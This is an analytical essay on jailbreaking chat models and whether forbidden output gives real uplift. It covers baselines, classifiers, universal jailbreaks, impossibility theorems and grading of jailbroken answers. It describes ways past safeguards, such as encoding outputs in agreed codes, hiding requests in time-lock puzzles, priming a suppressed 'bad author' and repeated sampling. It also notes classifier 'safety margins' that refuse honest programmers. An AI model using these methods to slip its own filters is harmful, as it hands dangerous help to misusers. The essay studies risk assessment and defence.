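# Eliciting Harmful Text and Gaining Dangerous Capability from AI Models

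## Harmful text, uplift and the question between them

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies forbid their chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help users build chemical or biological weapons, write ransomware, or cause many lesser harms. Users keep finding ways around these rules. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about how much this matters, partly because it is easy to confuse getting forbidden text from a model with gaining a dangerous ability from it.

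Ann and Ben are two invented users. Ann, a student, spends an evening rewording a question until a chat model gives her a paragraph about making a nerve agent. She posts a screenshot, but she doesn't know whether the paragraph is correct and has no laboratory to test it in. Ben intends to carry out an attack and has no training for it. For five months he brings a model one problem after another, such as which plan suits his resources, what order to do things in, and why last week's attempt failed. The answers are correct and fit together, and by the end Ben can do something he could not have learned from reading the web.

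Ann and Ben both got harmful text, meaning output that a model's rules forbid, whether or not it is correct or useful. If the only test is whether a user can get harmful text, Ann's evening and Ben's five months count as the same failure, even though Ben also got uplift and Ann almost certainly did not.

### Uplift needs a baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the best means available without it. The baseline is the internet, books, and any unguarded models the person could use instead. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio U = HAI / H, where H is how well people do on a task with ordinary tools and HAI is how well they do with the model as well. If people score 20 out of 100 without the model and 50 with it, U is 2.5. If they score zero without the model and anything above zero with it, the ratio is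 infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of an entirely new ability. The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show how often people succeed. A rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand gives U = 5, and so does a far more alarming rise from one in ten to five in ten.

By this definition, Ann's paragraph can be worthless in several ways. If it is wrong, it adds nothing to what she could do, and anyone who acted on it would waste time and materials. If it is right but sits on a public web page, her baseline already included it. If it is right and hard to find, it is still only one of many steps, and she cannot do the rest. Red teams, people a developer pays or invites to find and report ways past its safeguards, seldom distinguish these cases. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely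 include a comparison with what a motivated person could do using web search.

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model counts as providing uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from a body inside the American standards agency NIST, instead recommends that developers include existing AI models in the baseline.

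Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives an example of how a rating can depend on what other tools can do. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated well above zero. The same jailbreak rates zero today, even though the model does exactly the same thing, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

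A fixed baseline such as 2021 is right for measuring how far AI as a whole has changed what misusers can do. A moving baseline is right for measuring what would change if this one model disappeared, but it lets five companies that release equally dangerous models each truthfully report that their own adds little. OpenAI addresses this problem in a separate clause. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that the company publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Those terms date from April 2025, and as of August 2026 OpenAI was planning to rewrite them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

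### Safeguards and the ways past them

Safeguards are measures meant to keep users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers use refusal training to teach the model to decline dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those classified as dangerous. Software and staff monitor usage for patterns of misuse, and the company bans the accounts it catches. Some developers also offer their most capable versions only to customers they have vetted.

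*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. The developers start with a written list of what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model, which is trained to answer everything, then writes example questions and answers of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another checks the answer as the model produces it, estimating at each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer is cut off. The input classifier is also meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

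A stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company had released that June, describes a deliberate "safety margin": the company's cybersecurity classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through. As a result, programmers doing honest work have some of their requests refused.

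A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for only a few requests, or one kind of request. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that gets answers to nearly all forbidden requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which reaches into the safety margin but generally no further, though its output can still look striking in a screenshot.

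People define "universal" differently. Sharma and colleagues require a method to work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and to bring out highly detailed, specific information. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires an attack success rate (the share of forbidden requests that a method gets answered) of more than 75% in at least one domain. A method could meet that threshold and still be of little use to Ben if the unanswered requests covered the hard steps.

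Universal jailbreaks are a concern because of what someone like Ben is thought to need. Sharma and colleagues name three conditions for significant uplift to a non-expert. The information must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert usually cannot check it. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions the person needs answered. And the help must be detailed, correct and specific, because general knowledge is not enough. A made-up example shows how demanding this is. Suppose Ben's project depends on 40 answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and he cannot spot a wrong one. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 99% per answer, it is about 67%. Real projects are more forgiving because a failed attempt shows that something went wrong, but a novice may not know which answers were wrong.

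### Two targets

A developer who wants to prevent misuse could aim at either of two things.

Target A is that no input any user can send will ever get a forbidden output from the model.

Target B is that each kind of misuser who matters in a domain would need more resources to get reliable uplift from the model than they are willing to spend.

A single counterexample, such as Ann's screenshot, refutes a claim to have met Target A. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it suspects "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", and several impossibility theorems support that view. It aimed instead for something close to Target B, in which jailbreaks are either narrow or very expensive to produce, and monitoring detects and shuts down the attacks that succeed. Anthropic sells the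 model and benefits from a target that tolerates some failures. That is a good reason to want evidence from outside the company, but it has no bearing on whether the target is the right one.

"Costs" in Target B needs unpacking. Evasion cost is the time or money a user spends getting past safeguards. Some of it is a one-off cost, such as the work of finding a method that then serves for every request. Some is a per-request cost, which comes back each time: repeated tries, or a new account after a ban. Write F for the one-off cost, c for the cost per request, n for the number of requests the project takes, and W for the most that the misuser will spend on getting this help. Target B then asks that

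F + n × c > W

for every misuser who matters. W depends on the baseline as well as on the misuser's determination, since nobody spends a thousand hours extracting from a guarded model what an unguarded one gives away free. In that situation W is close to zero, the developer meets Target B without effort, and the world is no safer for it.

A model that meets Target A could still miss Target B, because a user might assemble something dangerous from answers that no rule forbids. Researchers have devised a formal measure of the misuse uplift gained this way. A model can also fail Target A every day and still meet Target B, if it leaks only the sort of paragraph Ann got.

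Target B is meaningful if the difficulty it adds for misusers reduces harm. This requires the model's help to be a real bottleneck, so that losing it makes an attack less likely or less severe. It also requires that the people deterred have no equally good alternative. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can therefore remove.

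It is achievable if developers can make misuse difficult and keep it difficult, and the second part looks harder. One person has to put in the effort F to find a method, but if that person publishes it, F falls to nearly nothing for everyone else until the developer blocks the method. Monitoring and bans mostly raise c, so they still have some effect after a method leaks. Developers also have to do this without refusing so many honest requests that customers stop using the product.

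### Where the answer may differ

How well safeguards work depends heavily on how many requests the harm takes. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expects people who want a model's guidance on weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. With n that large, even a little extra effort per request adds up, a narrow jailbreak leaves most of the work undone, and the developer has many chances to detect the misuse. None of that helps when a single request is enough. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance covers sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. In these cases the output is itself the harm, so a developer has little choice but to get as near to Target A as possible. Cybersecurity has cases of both kinds. Anthropic's draft scale normally gives a narrow jailbreak a lower score, but it lets raters go higher when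 a single output is bad enough, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software.

Who is asking also matters. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the image of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials, staff and access the actor needs to reach it. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones.

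A novice needs help with most of the steps, so the help must be correct and cover nearly everything. Experts need help with only a few steps and can discard wrong answers, so a narrow jailbreak might supply the one missing piece, although their baseline is high and the gain may be small. A state can afford almost any expense a developer could add to evading safeguards. If a state programme is the misuser of concern, the developer probably can't meet Target B by making jailbreaks more expensive, and it is more useful to ask whether the model gives the programme anything it does not already have.

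Developers' thresholds follow these divisions. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. One way it can reach the "Critical" level is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for capabilities that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

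How many of the steps toward harm a model can supply depends on the domain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that harm to public safety often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. A biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work, and a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which no chat model can provide. Controls on these physical requirements may do more to prevent an attack than any classifier. A cyberattack can happen entirely online, so a capable model can carry out steps itself, while in biology it could only explain them.

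The misusers of most concern also vary by domain. Much of the worry about biological and chemical weapons is that models will enable more people to make them, which is why novices get so much attention. Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks reserves its top score for capability gain for output that matches a domain expert's or significantly speeds experts up. Experts are better at checking answers and need fewer of them, so two of the obstacles Ben faces are weaker for them. Tight cyber safeguards are also harder to design, because network defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers.

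## What the impossibility theorems prove, and whether they reach uplift

Nearly all the theorems about jailbreaks concern Target A. They give conditions under which no training method or filter can guarantee that a model never produces a forbidden output, so they predict events like Ann's screenshot. Whether they also apply to Ben's case, in which he needs many correct answers, depends on assumptions that are easy to miss when people quote only the conclusions.

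### A model as a mixture of good and bad authors

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves the best-known of these results. It assumes that every sentence has a true score for any given behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). For politeness, an insult might score −0.9 and a thank-you +0.8. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might produce next, so it depends on the prompt. In these terms, a jailbreak is a prompt that pushes the average well below zero.

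They then write the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the ill-behaved source's share before any prompt. For example, a model trained on both polite and abusive web pages contains something like a polite author and an abusive author. Safety training makes α tiny but usually leaves it above zero.

The theorem needs two more assumptions. First, the bad source's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after any prompt. Second, the sources must remain distinguishable. In text generated by P₋, each new sentence must on average be more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale. When β is large, a single sentence is enough to identify the source.

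Under these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Counted in sentences, the prompt needs a length of only

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which author is writing. Before the prompt, the odds of the bad author against the good one are α to 1 − α. After a prompt s, they are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

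If the bad author writes the prompt, the second assumption means that each sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s), so at least one text of k sentences raises it above βk. The odds in favor of the bad author grow exponentially with the length of that text, so a long enough text makes them high however low they start. Once they reach about 4/ε to 1, the model continues almost exactly as the bad author would.

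Suppose log 1/α is 20 and β is 5. The bad author then starts with a share of about two in a billion, and each sentence multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. After four sentences the odds are even. With ε = 0.01, the odds have to reach 400 to 1, and the formula gives (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/5, or about 5.2 sentences. If better training made the bad author a thousand times rarer, the bound would grow by only 1.4 sentences.

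These values fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models on behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. The ranges were 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. Because nobody can extract the bad author from a real model, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable as a stand-in. Text from the copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the number predicted from the fitted values.

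Some common defences lengthen the prompt an attack needs but don't rule it out. If a developer samples 100 answers and returns the best-behaved one, the bound in the example grows by less than a sentence. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good author, so the user has to write more in total, and the extra grows with the length of the replies.

Later experiments support the account of shifting odds, but not a constant β. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed as its prompt contained more text typical of a persona it normally avoids, such as a narcissist. The share of in-character answers stayed low, rose suddenly and then flattened, as it would if evidence accumulated steadily. Their formula's predictions had a correlation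 of 0.98 with results it had not been fitted to. But each example counted for less than the one before. If evidence grew only with the square root of the number of sentences, the 5.2 sentences in the example would become 27. Wolf and colleagues allow for a β that shrinks in this way, and a suitable prompt still exists.

The theorem does not apply to a behaviour that a model lacks altogether, since α is then zero. If a developer kept some piece of knowledge out of a model entirely, the argument would not apply to that knowledge.

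### Judging text by what it means

Wolf's theorem concerns a model on its own, but companies put classifiers around their models, and a second group of theorems deals with such filters. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether any filter could reliably judge outputs by their meaning, for example by whether a piece of code is malware. Their first argument rests on Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is harmful.

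For any program, it is possible to write a second one that runs the first and then, if the first ever finishes, deletes the user's files. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

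Glukhov and colleagues accept that undecidability does not strictly apply to real outputs, because these have a maximum length. Their theorem for that case assumes that a model can rewrite its output in any code a user specifies, and that a filter must treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. The filter cannot determine which codes the user can decode. For any harmless text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so a filter that follows the rule has to block everything or nothing.

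This second theorem bears less on uplift than it seems to, because it puts no limit on the code. A suitable code can turn a poem about spring into a recipe for a nerve agent, but anyone who devised such a code for a given poem must already have had the recipe, so the model added nothing. The remaining worry is that a model composes the dangerous text itself and then disguises it with a simple code agreed in advance. Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 might not disguise text this way reliably. That obstacle shrinks as models improve.

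They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where perfect protection is rarely possible, and use access controls and user monitoring. This approach is close to Target B. They also point out that users can assemble forbidden outputs from permitted ones, which later researchers tested with benchmarks.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how far the undecidability argument extends. If a model can produce every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists because the forbidden outputs form a finite list, but no general procedure produces that list from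 the length limit.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a very low error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than one time in a million, or as rarely as one likes. Their proof uses a list of approved strings that nobody could compile in practice, so it does not give developers a way to build such a filter. But it does show that developers cannot tell from undecidability alone how often a filter will fail.

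Attackers don't pick outputs at random, so Amer and colleagues treat them separately. The expected loss per use is at least the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, times the minimum loss that such an output causes. With one attacker in a million uses, a 1% success rate and a loss of $100 million (all invented figures), the product is $1 per use. The theorems apply only to the second number, and they rule out only a general guarantee that it is zero. Its size has to be measured. The third number depends on whether the output helps the attacker at all.

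One of their results comes closer to addressing uplift. They consider a filter that must decide whether a message would lead its reader to do harm, and prove that this problem is undecidable if the reader follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They add that the result applies to a person only if that person would do the same. Ben misreads instructions and runs out of materials, so the result does not apply to him.

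They also found that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of banned actions if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one. This matters for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself through software tools, because the developer can put controls on the actions as well as on the text. It doesn't help when a person reads an answer and acts on it elsewhere.

### Filters that run faster than the model

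A filter is useful only if it runs in a reasonable time, so *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with limited computing power. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to open, and extra processors don't speed it up. In the proof, a prompt that looks harmless hides a harmful request inside a puzzle. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle and carries out the request, but a filter that has to run much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

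The result holds under standard cryptographic assumptions, but it concerns a model that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof. This model searches its prompts for puzzles and follows any instructions it finds inside them. They acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior", and a developer would have little apparent reason to build one on purpose. The theorem also covers only filters that read prompts, not filters that read the model's answers or have access to its internal workings. If a hidden request makes the model write out a plain recipe for a nerve agent, a classifier that reads the answer can still block it.

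They prove a separate theorem for output filters, in which the harm of an output is hidden in a puzzle. They note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Instructions for a known weapon are usually easier to spot, though instructions for an entirely new one might not be.

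Ball and colleagues answer the charge that all this is artificial by pointing to cryptography, where contrived weaknesses have often turned into real attacks. In 2016, somebody stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a type of flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. Such precedents are a reason to take the theorem seriously, but they don't show how much work an attack on a particular classifier would take.

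*Emergence World* (2026), a paper about a platform for testing groups of AI agents, combines the results of Wolf, Glukhov and Ball to conclude that training and filtering make attacks harder but cannot guarantee safety by themselves. The conclusion about guarantees is a fair reading of the theorems. It is also plausible that training and filtering make attacks harder, but the theorems don't establish this in any unit that matters to a developer. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a prompt in sentences, which doesn't show how much money or effort an attack takes.

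Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the premise that safety training makes harmful outputs rarer without bringing their probability to zero. They argue that some harmful outputs will get past a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. To test this, they put several filters around a range of models and raised the limit from 1 query to 64. One filter samples several answers and picks the one with the lowest risk score. With that filter, a small model, LLaMA-3.2, gave harmful outputs 42% of the time at 1 query, 28% at 16 and 26% at 64. The much larger Nemotron-3-Super went from 24% to 12% to 9%.

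Dutt and colleagues interpret these figures as a floor above zero, which looks reasonable for the small model but doubtful for the large one. Between 1 query and 16, each quadrupling of the limit cut the large model's rate by about 29% on average, and the next quadrupling cut it by 25%, so the rate was still falling almost as fast when the experiment stopped. The theory doesn't require a permanent floor either. One of their bounds is proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the set of harmful outputs and m is the number of queries, so it shrinks towards zero as the queries increase.

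A more basic problem with applying the result to commercial products is that the filters in the experiment had to return one of the model's own answers, whereas a real product can discard them all and return a standard refusal. A filter that always refused would produce no harmful output, but nobody would buy the product, so the real constraint is the trade-off between blocking harmful output and answering honest requests.

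The labels are also crude. An automatic rule labeled outputs harmful based on signs such as step-by-step instructions and hacking vocabulary, and no human judged them, as Dutt and colleagues acknowledge. A textbook explanation of a common website flaw could be labeled harmful. The experiment is evidence that harmful text is hard to eliminate, but Dutt and colleagues did not test whether anyone could do anything with that text.

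### Does "ill-behaved" include "correct"?

Wolf's theorem has the same gap between text and ability because it scores single sentences. An insult, an empty boast about making poison and a correct first step in making it might all score −1. The scores can also be hard to assign. *Position* (2025), a paper criticising research on attacks against language models, points out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that non-experts struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work.

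The theorem can apply to dangerous help as well as bad manners, because its scale can measure anything. Suppose the scale gives −1 to correct, detailed help with a weapon and +1 to everything else, including recipes that don't work. Suppose also that it rates whole answers instead of sentences, which Wolf and colleagues describe as possible, with different values for α and β. If a model can give competent dangerous help and training has only made that help rare, then the help is a suppressed source with α above zero, and the theorem applies to it as long as it meets the other assumptions.

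Those assumptions are harder to meet for useful help. A competent author would have to keep giving correct help after every possible prompt, even one full of mistakes, whereas an abusive author can be abusive about anything. But a capable model with a thin layer of refusal training may come close enough to meeting them. Wolf's examples are trivial, but that isn't enough to show that the theorem doesn't apply to useful help.

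A stronger reason is that the theorem limits only the length of the prompt. A safe's combination may be six digits long and still take a thief a million guesses to find. The theorem does not bound the one-off effort of finding a method, which is F in Target B. It also assumes a bare model that answers every prompt, with no classifiers, monitoring or bans.

Wolf and colleagues narrow the gap between knowing that a prompt exists and being able to find one. They prove that most texts by the bad author work if they are long enough. In the example above, a text would need between 10 and 40 sentences to succeed nine times in ten, depending on how much the strength of the evidence varies. So a person with access to the bad author has very little searching to do.

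If the bad author must be competent, an attacker who wants correct help with a weapon from a guarded model first needs text from a source that already gives correct help with that weapon. Anyone who has such a source has a high baseline and little reason to bother with the guarded model. If the author only has to be compliant, a weak model without safeguards might serve as the source, and the theorem becomes much more worrying for uplift.

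The proof's arithmetic suggests an answer if we split the bad author into two people, an expert who helps with anything and a bluffer who also helps with anything but gets it wrong. A prompt can make both more likely relative to the author who refuses, but it changes the odds between expert and bluffer only if one of them was more likely to write it. If those odds start at 9 to 1 in the expert's favour, a prompt that shows willingness but has no technical content leaves them at 9 to 1, because both are equally likely to write it. A compliant source is enough in this case, because the competence comes from the model.

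Now suppose the prompt has six sentences, each with a mistake that makes it 2.7 times more likely to come from the bluffer. The odds fall to about 1 to 45. The model complies, but its help is probably wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether real models behave like this. The researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made later, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Adding up numbers is very different from designing a weapon, but the result suggests that a clumsy source may do little to reduce a modern reasoning model's competence.

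The experiments of Wolf and Bigelow don't settle the question, because they tested traits such as agreeableness and narcissism, which take no expertise to display. On present evidence, it would be rash to assume that only a competent source would suffice. Benchmarks that measure the accuracy of jailbroken models provide more direct evidence.

### Many tries and many steps

Ann needs to succeed only once. If each try has a 5% chance of getting a forbidden answer, and the tries are independent, her chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Ben needs every step to go right, so errors compound, as in the earlier example of 40 answers. If each step has a 95% chance of going right, his chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

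The way researchers count success can hide this difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that when a request counts as a success if any try works, anyone can raise a jailbreak's measured success rate by trying more often, as long as the model's answers vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every try works. A jailbreak that works half the time scores 99.9% over ten tries on the lenient measure and 0.1% on the strict one, so an attack success rate means little without the number of tries and the rule for combining them.

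The 99.4% figure is also too high for many real cases, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all requests have a 10% chance of being answered on each try and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but even 100 tries will get answers to only about half of the requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes a smooth spread of difficulty and finds that the share of unanswered requests then shrinks much more slowly than the simple formula implies. This hardly matters for Ann, who can switch to an easier request, but Ben can't switch if his project depends on the requests that remain unanswered.

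The 36%, in turn, may be too low, because people can correct mistakes. If Ben notices every wrong answer and gets one fresh try at each, his chance per step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and his chance over 20 steps to 95%. Between these extremes, much depends on how good he is at noticing:

| How Ben deals with wrong answers | Chance per step | Chance over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Notices none | 95% | 36% |
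| Notices half and retries each once | 97.4% | 59% |
| Asks three times and takes the majority answer | 99.3% | 86% |
| Notices all and retries each once | 99.75% | 95% |

Ben doesn't need to recognise a mistake to take the majority answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that used voting at each step to complete a puzzle of over a million steps without an error. Voting works when separate answers go wrong in different ways, but a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer three times. Voting also requires deciding whether answers agree, which is easy for moves in a puzzle and much harder for a novice comparing two long technical explanations.

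Repetition works well against refusals but less well against errors, because a wrong answer is often not obvious to the user. In computing, many errors become apparent within seconds, when a program crashes or a login fails. In a laboratory, a mistake may become apparent only weeks later, when the final product doesn't work, and Ben still has to find out which step went wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as three separate tasks. The last row of the table assumes that Ben can do the first two every time and the third 95% of the time. If he knows only that the whole project has failed, he may have to start again. Two complete attempts at 36% each give him a 59% chance but take twice the time and materials, and the chance is lower if he follows the same wrong instruction twice.

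This arithmetic treats mistakes as independent for simplicity, but they tend to cluster on the hardest steps. It also leaves out that Ben can do some steps without a model, that others depend on manual skill no text provides, and that he may have more than one route to his goal.

Models are improving, too. Sinha and colleagues show that, if errors are independent and go uncorrected, the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success rises steeply with its accuracy per step. A model has an even chance of completing about 13 steps without error at 95% accuracy, about 69 at 99% and nearly 700 at 99.9%. A developer who relies on its model's mistakes to protect the public will lose that protection as the model improves.

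Safeguards have to provide the protection that the mistakes no longer provide. If a jailbreak works on 5% of tries, Ben needs 400 tries on average to get answers to 20 questions, and 380 of them fail. If the developer bans an account after every 100 blocked requests, he loses three or four accounts. A reliable universal jailbreak would reduce the 400 tries to about 20, which is why red teams put so much work into measuring how hard one is to find.

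Ben is also unlikely to be the only person trying. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of completing such a project, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. One success is enough to harm the public, so it matters how many people safeguards discourage from starting, as well as how many of those who start fail.

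## Benchmark tests of how accurate jailbroken models are

A jailbroken model helps Ben only if its answers are right, but most published tests of jailbreaks don't check whether they are. Researchers send a model a list of forbidden requests, and a grader, usually another language model, decides which replies count as successes. The attack success rate is therefore a measure of how often the model complied, or seemed to.

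### Scoring answers without checking them

In 2023 a research team reported that GPT-4 answered 43% of forbidden questions translated into Scots Gaelic. The example reply they gave looked like the start of bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and read the full replies. Most were empty or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

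Souly's team then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared them with the scores of automatic graders. One common grader looks for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. Its scores were 0.48 too high on average. The team's own grader, StrongREJECT, was off by 0.01. It computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

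where "refused" is 0 or 1 and a language model rates the other two between 0 and 1. By this measure, most of the 37 jailbreaks they tried did much worse than their inventors had reported. An attacker who used the best of the 37 for each question would still have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models tested, though that attacker would have to recognise the best answer.

StrongREJECT doesn't check answers against outside sources, so it can give a high score to a convincing but wrong answer. It also uses questions to which a person with internet access could find a good answer within an hour. This makes the replies easier to judge and safer to publish, but it means that even a perfect score is no evidence of uplift.

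Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether jailbreak graders can detect answers with invented facts. They took 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal material and replaced the facts with invented ones, keeping the menacing tone. They then ran five published grading methods on four language models each. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the grader still counted more than 80% of the altered answers as successful jailbreaks. One method accepted at least 98% of them on all four models.

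The same researchers asked models directly, without jailbreaks, about financial fraud and about making drugs, explosives and firearms. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models scored between 46% and 62%. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, they scored in the sixties. Earlier jailbreak studies had reported that older and weaker models answered nearly every request on a standard list of harmful requests. Many of the answers those studies counted as successes probably sounded knowledgeable but were wrong.

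It is harder to say how much the models knew. The answer key came partly from underground manuals and forums, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with a source that was wrong. The models chose the right answer at least once in three tries on 82% to 84% of questions. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models therefore have a lot of hidden knowledge, but random guessing among four options would get at least one right answer in three tries on 58% of questions.

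Graders that check facts accept fewer false answers, but they still accept many. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies in which a model gave a plausible but false answer instead of refusing. Five existing graders accepted between 57% and 96% of these, with StrongREJECT accepting the most. Wu's team built a grader that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one and checks whether the steps would work in that order. It accepted 42%. Nobody verified that every reply was false, so a few of these acceptances may be correct. The team also used the grader to recheck multi-step answers that four older datasets had labelled as successes. It rejected between 22% and 51% of the answers in three of the datasets and none in the fourth.

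Suppose a jailbreak produces 100 correct answers, 400 polished false ones and 500 refusals. Then 10% of the responses are useful, but a grader that accepts all the correct answers and 95.5% of the false ones would give an attack success rate of 48%.

Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing it with human judgments, but this doesn't settle whether the grader is accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the labels about 90% of the time. On one set, more than a third of the answers that the weakest grader counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Two papers could therefore report quite different success rates for the same jailbreak just because they used different graders.

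In Wu's tests, StrongREJECT agreed with human labels more often than any other grader but also accepted the most false answers. This is probably because the human-labelled set contained few polished falsehoods, so a grader could do well on it without being able to detect them. All 77 multi-step successes that Wu's team rechecked from that set passed the fact-check.

Checking answers against the web also makes uplift harder to measure, because a search can confirm only what is already public, which Ben's baseline includes. Unpublished answers would therefore help him most, but a grader that relies on search is least able to verify them.

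### Harmless questions with known answers

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models treat these questions as forbidden, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers against the known ones.

The researchers first measured each model's normal accuracy. They then made the model refuse the topic by instructing it to, training it on examples of refusals, or rewording the questions. The rewording turned arithmetic problems about apples into problems about bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. Because rewording might also make a problem harder, the researchers wrote a parallel version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a question only if the model could solve that version. Finally, they applied eight jailbreaks and compared the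 accuracy of the answers with the original figure.

The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (B − J)/B

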